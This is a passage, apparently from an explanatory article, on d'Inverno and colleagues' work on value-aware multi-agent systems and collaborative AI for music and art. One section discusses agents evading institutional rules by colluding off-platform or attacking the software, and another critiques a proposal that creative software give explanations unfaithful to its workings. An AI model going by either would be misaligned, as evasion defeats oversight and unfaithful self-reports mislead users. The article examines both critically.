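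A search like this finds the best rule for a given equation and a given set of simulated people. Osman notes that economists have many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index and the Palma ratio, and the tax that minimises one doesn't necessarily minimise another. Real taxpayers may also react to a rule in ways the simulation doesn't allow for. The method seems most useful for comparing policies that people have already proposed. In one project Osman reports, experts classified policies by whether they were hostile to the poor, and in simulations the policies classified as hostile led to more inequality than the others.

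### The roadmap

Osman and d'Inverno see four challenges for the field: representing values, combining different people's values, using values to make decisions, and aligning whole systems of agents. Their taxonomy begins to address representation, and the scoring of norms is part of the work on aligning whole systems.

Combining values is difficult even when everyone agrees on what the values mean. Suppose three members of a community give privacy an importance of 0, 0 and 0.9. If the community wants the smallest total disagreement, it should choose 0, which ignores the third member. If it wants to keep the largest disagreement as small as possible, it should choose 0.45, which none of the members chose. Lera-Leri and colleagues have a method that covers both principles and the range between them, but choosing a principle is a moral decision that can't be settled mathematically. Osman and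 d'Inverno want to extend the method from single weights to entire taxonomies, where people may also disagree about what a value means.

On decisions, Osman and d'Inverno suggest adding values to BDI agents and building agents that infer other agents' values from their actions. They also suggest that agents could negotiate by persuading one another to change their values, which might allow agreements that would otherwise be impossible. This is risky when one party is a machine and the other a person. Software that changes a user's values to reach a deal is close to the hidden agency that d'Inverno and his co-authors had objected to in the manifesto, unless the user knows exactly what the software is doing.

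Osman later grouped much of this under the name "value awareness". A value-aware system identifies and understands a person's values, follows them, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of them. Explanation is the main addition to ordinary value alignment, because a system could behave well without being able to explain which values its actions serve. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) compares value awareness to how firefighters assess a building, its occupants and the burning materials before they act. Osman acknowledges that research on value-based explanation is still underdeveloped.

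### Doctors and firefighters

The most developed application is at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, where the researchers work with doctors on the four standard principles of medical ethics. Three doctors took part in the discussion that Osman and d'Inverno report, and all three ranked the principles in the same order:

1. Justice, or the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs
2. Non-maleficence, or not causing harm
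3. Autonomy, or respect for patients' own decisions
4. Beneficence, or preventing harm and providing benefits

The doctors said this was the order, at least at their hospital. Three people are too few to establish even that, though their agreement suggests that doctors can express their values as a ranking. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one principle matters than the next. A program can convert it into numbers, but justice could then count slightly more than beneficence or ten times as much, so the same treatment might get quite different scores.

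The rest of the hospital project was still in progress when Osman described it in 2025. The team was compiling patient cases, each listing the patient's condition, an action, and the change that followed. Doctors were to mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle, and an algorithm would then search for the formulas that best matched their answers. The researchers want to use these formulas to give doctors feedback on possible actions and to assess entire medical protocols. Osman reports no results on whether the feedback improves decisions.

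Osman describes similar plans for firefighters. Recruits bring their own values, which may differ from those of their department, and training in simulations could bring the two closer. But a department's values can conflict in a real fire. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of evacuating a building when the fire is intense and nobody knows what state the building is in. Going in may save lives, but it may also be unprofessional because it puts the firefighter's life at risk.

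The published experiments on this conflict use simulated firefighters. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the simulation has 400 possible states and five actions. The researchers created five value systems that balance these two values differently, and gave each one to three agents. This is a good way to test a learning algorithm because the researchers know the correct answer in advance, but it can't show whether training would change what a human recruit does.

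### Who has the last word?

Conscientious design is supposed to involve everyone who builds, owns or uses a system. But the owner's values take priority when the system is first designed, and although users' values come first when it is evaluated, the owner decides whether to release a new version. Noriega and colleagues write that the owner "has the last word". This is realistic, since the owner pays for the system, but it is in tension with their objection, in the 2021 article, that the company behind the online game League of Legends alone decides what breaks the game's honour rules. In the same article they describe a "fairness" norm at Uber, which assigns the nearest car but favours drivers with better ratings. A driver with a few unfair reviews might not consider that fair.

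People who are affected by a system without using it have even less say. Noriega and colleagues call them indirect stakeholders and define them as having no part in the decisions. In Easyrider, they include the residents of the cities the trains serve.

The method also assumes that the owner, builders and users can reach a consensus. When they can't, the suggested heuristics are to measure something extra that matters to the dissatisfied party, change the weights, or relax the thresholds. Adding a measurement may improve the system, but relaxing a threshold only makes the same system score better.

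Osman and Sierra (2018), in *Responsible Technologies*, imagine a better way to handle disagreement. A parent asks the uHelp community to add ID card numbers to members' profiles because a school requires them from anyone collecting a child. Some members object that this violates their privacy. The app reports that 55% think security matters more and 45% think privacy does, so a simple vote would leave nearly half the community unhappy. After more discussion, they agree to make the number optional, and the app stops asking members who leave it out to collect children from school. Averaging the two sides' weights would not have produced this compromise, because somebody had to think of it. But the example is fictional, and so is the software that turns the agreement into a new version of the app without a programmer.

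Osman and d'Inverno note that members who still disagree can leave and find a group that suits them better. This works for a babysitting network, but a driver who depends on one platform for a living can't leave so easily.

### Agents that act outside the institution

The approach is strong against capable or hostile agents because it never relies on their good intentions. Noriega and colleagues assume that an agent's reasoning is hidden and that the agent may be malevolent. If the rules forbid an action and the software works, the action has no effect inside the institution, however clever the agent is.

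Rules that rely on penalties are weaker, though. In Easyrider, travel agencies post a bond to cover any harm they cause and pay a fine when something goes wrong. Noriega and colleagues suggest that an agency could consider itself satisfied if its fines stay below a fixed amount each year. An agency that thinks this way treats the fine as a business cost and may break the rule whenever that is profitable.

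Agents can also cooperate through channels the institution doesn't monitor. Two travel agencies could agree by email to raise their prices, and their sales on Easyrider would still follow the rules. In a footnote, the manifesto discusses a similar case in which contestants on a television game show form coalitions to vote together. The designers can accept the collective vote without regulating how the contestants reached it, or they can bring the whole negotiation into the system. The second option gives them more control, but only if the contestants have no other way to talk.

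A more capable agent might attack the software itself. Integrity, as Noriega and colleagues define it, rules this out, but engineers have to meet that requirement, and the WIT pattern does not explain how to do so against an agent that is better than they are at finding flaws. Noriega and colleagues also do not present their method as a general solution to the value alignment problem. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza describe this kind of online system as a closed world, in which all activity passes through the system's own interface, and accept that many AI systems are not like this. They treat the values of individual agents as a separate problem. For example, a city's traffic system could tell self-driving cars to avoid a road, but whether a car obeyed would depend on how its makers had designed it.

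## What does he think AI should do for artists and musicians?

Although d'Inverno and his colleagues expect software agents in online institutions to have their own goals, and use rules to restrain them, he would rather software for art had none. He and Jon McCormack, a researcher at Monash University in Melbourne, set out this view in *Heroic vs Collaborative AI for the Arts* (d'Inverno and McCormack, 2015). They use "heroic AI" for systems that researchers build to create art alone, and "collaborative AI" for systems that support, challenge and provoke human artists. "Heroic" refers to the Romantic picture of the lone genius, though they add that the real hero is the programmer.

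D'Inverno and his co-author see no reason in principle why software couldn't match or surpass human art, but they doubt that people would value it in the same way. Audiences, they argue, care that an artist chose to make something and went through a process to make it. Elephants' paintings attract brief curiosity, but nobody builds museums for them. Few people want to watch two chess programs play each other, even though the programs can beat almost everyone. They also worry that automation, such as a camera that detects smiles or adds a "retro" filter, takes creative decisions away from the photographer and pushes everyone's pictures towards one idea of what looks good.

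The elephant comparison is weak. Few people think elephants paint as well as Rembrandt, but d'Inverno and McCormack grant that machines might. Their point about choice also needs more support. In a footnote they say that programming a machine to choose to make art would not solve the problem, without explaining why. By d'Inverno's own definition, a machine with motivations generates its own goals, and one of those goals could be to paint. To exclude such a machine, they need something beyond autonomy, which d'Inverno later looked for in human experience.

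### What a collaborator should do

The two want a collaborating system to respond to work in progress, propose alternatives, recombine earlier material and give feedback, all without getting in the way. But the motivations and artistic choices should remain the artist's. They explain this using d'Inverno's early definitions, under which even a paintbrush is an agent while a painter uses it. They want software to do far more than a brush, but to be an agent in the same sense.

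D'Inverno and McCormack also say that the Lennon in everyone wants a McCartney, which is hard to reconcile with this. McCartney could challenge Lennon partly because he had his own taste and could refuse to play a song he disliked. Software without motivations can surprise a musician, but it has no view of its own to defend. They recognise the difficulty and suspect that artists don't really want an equal. But another of their papers, *On the Future of Computers and Creativity*, calls for people to treat computers as "creative agents and collaborative partners" instead of tools.

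The two kinds of system can also be hard to tell apart. The artist Harold Cohen worked for decades on AARON, a program that makes pictures. Nobody intervenes once AARON has started an image, so it looks autonomous and heroic while making any one picture. But Cohen kept rewriting the code over those decades and threw out most of the results, so d'Inverno and McCormack regard the program as a vehicle for his own artistic aims.

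### The case for creative machines

Simon Colton has the more ambitious aim of winning recognition for his program The Painting Fool as an artist in its own right. But in *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, he, Pease and colleagues expect creative software to benefit society as a collaborator as well as an autonomous agent.

Colton also thinks that creative machines would make people appreciate human creativity more, much as they often prefer handmade furniture to factory products. He reports in Interalia Magazine's *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again* that none of the dozens of artists, musicians, poets and game designers he has met were worried about creative software, though some people who work in creative AI expect it to eliminate jobs and demoralise artists. The furniture comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because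 many people who would prefer a handmade table still buy the factory one, so respect for the craft can grow while fewer people make a living from it.

A stronger argument for Colton's programme is that research on heroic AI could produce better collaborators, even if nobody wants the art that machines make alone. A machine probably needs some way to judge its own work to make good art alone, and it needs to judge artists' work to give them useful feedback.

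D'Inverno had heard both sides in 2009 at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, which he organised with McCormack and the philosopher Margaret Boden. The seminar led to *Computers and Creativity* (2012), a collection whose 25 contributors included artists, musicians, computer scientists and philosophers. They disagreed most about whether a machine could ever be creative by itself. According to the editors' preface, *Why Does Computing Matter to Creativity?* (McCormack and d'Inverno, 2011), Cohen was highly sceptical, despite his years with AARON, and so was Frieder Nake, who had made computer art since the 1960s.

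Other contributors questioned the usual definition of creativity as producing something new and valuable. Alan Dorin and Kevin Korb dropped the value requirement and called a system creative if it consistently produces new patterns. Jürgen Schmidhuber defined creativity as making data that an observer can learn to compress, so that a good joke or melody reveals a regularity the listener had not noticed. Pachet thought virtuosity mattered more than creativity in jazz. He wanted to compute the "99% explainable stuff" and make real progress on the "1% magic".

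McCormack and d'Inverno end *Computers and Creativity* with 21 questions in four groups: how computers can enhance human creativity, whether people can properly value computer art, what computing reveals about creativity, and how schools and universities should teach computing and creativity together. They ask, for example, how much a computer can contribute before people think less of the result, and who is the author of a work assembled from other people's code. They also ask whether some designs are beyond human creativity however good the tools become, since computers have already found a few that people seemingly could not have.

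### Two meanings of "create"

D'Inverno's later objection to heroic AI is partly historical. In *A History of Creativity for Future AI Research* (Still and d'Inverno, 2016), he and Arthur Still, a psychologist at Durham University, argue that researchers inherited a narrow idea of creativity without noticing, and trace it to a translation of the Bible. In classical Latin, *creare* meant to bring something about by natural processes, as parents produce a child. St Jerome's fourth-century translation used the same word for God's making of the world, and readers took it to mean making something from nothing but ideas.

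Still and d'Inverno call the biblical sense of creativity G-creative, for God, and the older one N-creative, for nature. In their account, the psychologist J. P. Guilford revived the biblical sense in 1950 when he presented creativity as a measurable ability to have new ideas. Other researchers soon added that the results must be valuable, and AI researchers adopted this definition. It suits inventions and products for sale, but it doesn't suit the Lindisfarne Gospels very well, because people admire these eighth-century manuscripts more as the high point of a tradition than for their novelty.

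They prefer the American philosopher John Dewey's view, which is close to the older sense. For Dewey, creativity means engaging with the world attentively and with curiosity, which people can do in gardening or cooking as well as in art. *Can Machines Be Artists?* (Still and d'Inverno, 2019) gives the example of a teacher, Louise, whose pupils raced through their work to be first at her desk. She talked with them about slowing down and asking their own questions, and they began to do so. In Dewey's sense this made them more creative, whether or not they produced anything new.

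The history shows that novelty and value are not the only way to think about creativity, but it can't show that Guilford was wrong. D'Inverno and Still accept that the success or failure of new technologies may decide the matter. The older sense, which they call N-creativity, doesn't exclude machines. In 2016 they proposed a model in which self-motivated agents act on and change their social world, and said such a system would embody N-creativity.

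By 2019 they argued that a human artist needs human experience, which requires flesh. That is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether there could be artists of another kind. They grant that machines may one day produce exquisitely beautiful works, and they mention that Christie's sold a portrait generated by neural networks for $432,550 in 2018. The sale is some evidence against d'Inverno and McCormack's doubts about whether people would value such art, though the buyer may have been paying for novelty, as people do when they buy paintings made by elephants.

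### A trio from one guitar

D'Inverno's standard example of collaborative AI is the Reflexive Looper, which he helped Pachet's team at Sony develop. An ordinary loop pedal records a few bars and repeats them unchanged, which soon becomes boring. *Reflexive Loopers for Solo Musical Improvisation*, a 2013 paper by Pachet, Roy and colleagues, presents a system that adapts what it repeats.

The musician first gives the software a chord sequence and a tempo. As the musician plays, the software classifies each bar as bass, chords or melody and supplies the missing parts. If a guitarist is playing a solo, for example, it adds bass and chords. It searches the bars the guitarist has already played over the same chord and picks the one closest to the current playing in energy, number of notes and brightness of sound, so a quiet solo gets a quiet accompaniment. If the guitarist hasn't yet played anything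 suitable, that part stays silent.

The classifier works very well. The team trained it on one tune and tested it on seven others, all by the same guitarist. The published counts mistakenly include the training tune, but even if all 58 errors were in the seven test tunes, the classifier got more than 98% of their bars right.

There is much less evidence that it helps musicians. The paper describes one performance, in which Pachet himself played Miles Davis's "Solar" for just under three minutes. Pachet and colleagues write that musicians enjoyed the system much more than loop pedals or recorded backing bands, but they don't give the number of musicians or any ratings. *Rethinking Reflexive Looper for structured pop music* (2017) reports that the original version suited jazz guitar but not pop songs, which have a more fixed structure.

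D'Inverno and McCormack think the looper works because it has no musical intentions of its own. This also limits how far it can challenge anyone, since everything it plays comes from what the musician has just played.

### A drummer with a face

For their next experiment, d'Inverno and his colleagues gave the machine more musical independence. In *In a Silent Way* (McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), they trained a neural network on three hours of duets between drummers and saxophone or clarinet players. The network uses the previous three bars to predict what a drummer might play in the next one, then plays a version of it.

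Human players can see when a partner is unsure, so the researchers gave the drummer a simple cartoon face on a screen. The face smiled and looked at the player when the network's confidence in its prediction was high, and frowned and looked away when it was low. The player wore a wristband that measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a rough sign of emotion and effort, and sent the readings to the network.

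Seven experienced improvisers each played four three-minute sessions. The face showed the network's true confidence in one session and the reverse in another, and it was blank in the remaining two. After each session the players filled in a questionnaire about flow, a state of effortless concentration. The researchers averaged the three answers most relevant to music, on a scale up to 5:

| Face | Player 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
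|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Blank | 4.33 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 3.33 | 3.74 |
| Reversed | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.57 |

McCormack and colleagues report that the difference between the true and reversed faces is significant at the 99% level, but the published scores don't support this. A paired t-test, the method they say they used, gives t ≈ 1.4 and p ≈ 0.2, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Their 95% confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.83, is also too close to zero for a result significant at the 99% level. More than half of the total difference comes from player 7.

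The wristband made no noticeable difference to the players' experience or to the network's predictions. The researchers blame arm movements, which disturb the sensor.

One of the researchers, a saxophonist, also played with the drummer without knowing which face was true, and 96 people recruited online compared three pairs of one-minute extracts from the recordings. Overall, 55% thought the recording made with the true face had the better balance between drums and saxophone, and 53% found it more interesting. These totals don't match the results for the three pairs, which average 59% and 56%. Even the higher figures come from only three pairs, and listeners split almost evenly over balance on one of them.

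Later papers describe the findings more confidently than this justifies. *Towards the Generation of Musical Explanations with GPT-3* (2022), for example, states that the signals increased flow and improved the music.

Even this small study shows that musicians can play with such a face in view, and that they react to it very differently from one another. Player 4 did best with the false face, while player 5 preferred either face to none. But seven players are too few for a reliable average. If the true effect were as large as the observed one and players varied this much, a study would need about 30 players for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a larger study wouldn't show whether a machine helps musicians develop over months or years, which is the main promise of collaborative AI. To test that, researchers would have to follow musicians for much longer than these three-minute sessions.

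### Software that argues back

A cartoon face can show that a machine is unsure but not why. The saxophonist Martin Speake ran into this problem in 2015, when he performed for BBC Radio 3 with SpeakeSystem, a program that learns patterns from a player's notes and improvises in response. Afterwards he said that its replies sometimes made no sense to him. The program's designer explained that it occasionally forgot what it had learned, but couldn't say what had happened at any particular moment.

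Llano, d'Inverno and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Computational Creativity*, want people and creative software to be able to discuss the work while they are making it. They ask for four things:

- Mental models: the software represents its partner's goals and preferences as well as its own abilities.
- Long-term memory: it remembers earlier projects, including failures.
- Argumentation: it can defend an idea that its partner is about to reject.
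- Exposing the creative process: its partner can inspect how it reached an idea.

In an invented example, the software proposes a toothpaste advert in which someone gambles with their teeth, because dice and teeth are both white and cube-shaped. The advertising executive finds the connection too obscure. The software suggests a tagline, based on an earlier project, and argues that repulsive adverts are memorable. The executive then looks at a diagram of the ideas the software used and sees that dice and teeth are not directly connected, so the executive suggests blending the two images, which leads to the final advert.

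Colton is a co-author. Software that defends its ideas and says which picture it prefers is quite different from the looper, which simply serves the musician. But Llano and colleagues say the software must not take over or refuse to back down.

Llano and colleagues think explanations in art need not be faithful to what the software actually did, as long as they don't endanger trust. In one imagined reply, SpeakeSystem tells a listener that it was enjoying its partner's playing, although nothing in its design suggests that it can enjoy anything. This is hard to reconcile with the drummer experiment, whose main hypothesis was that musicians benefit when a machine shows its true state. Llano and colleagues did not test their proposal on users, so it is unclear whether artists would want these conversations or find them tiresome.

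### Songs on request

Generative AI can now produce a song in minutes, according to the introduction to an interview with Pachet in ESMH's *European AI music* (2025). Oliver Bown, who contributed to *Computers and Creativity*, says in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2025) that the powerful tools released around 2021 let researchers study "in the wild" what they had studied in laboratories. The Reflexive Looper and the AI drummer predate these tools.

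A song generator doesn't fit neatly into either of d'Inverno and McCormack's categories. It can write a whole song without an artist, as heroic AI would. But it does so because someone asked, so by d'Inverno's definition it is that person's agent and not autonomous. D'Inverno and McCormack mostly discussed heroic AI as a technical challenge for researchers trying to build a machine artist, and paid less attention to people who just want a song.

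The same technology can also be collaborative. In *Conversational music generation*, a talk about Google DeepMind's Lyria 3 music system, Cangea presents generation as an addition to the detailed controls musicians already have in their audio software. A musician who asks for a bass line, rejects it and rewrites the next one is collaborating with the system, whereas someone who accepts the first finished song has handed over most of the creative decisions. The distinction therefore now describes ways of using AI better than it describes the systems themselves. On this reading, d'Inverno and McCormack's worry about automation has become more pressing than their doubts about machine artists.

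D'Inverno has continued to work on these questions with musicians. His Goldsmiths homepage features "Ethical music making with AI", an event held in Barcelona in March 2023. In 2024 he had his first session with a new neural-network improviser. A 2025 talk on this work, *Improvisation and future directions for AI and Music*, took place at techUK in London.

In his talk *AI, creativity and all that jazz*, d'Inverno calls giving each other feedback on creative work "a profoundly human act". He thinks AI can help by creating safe spaces where feedback is encouraging and suited to the person. In 2015, he and McCormack had listed feedback among the things AI itself could offer artists. If feedback matters partly because another person has taken the trouble to listen, software that brings musicians together to discuss their playing would fit his view better than software that replaces the human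 listener.
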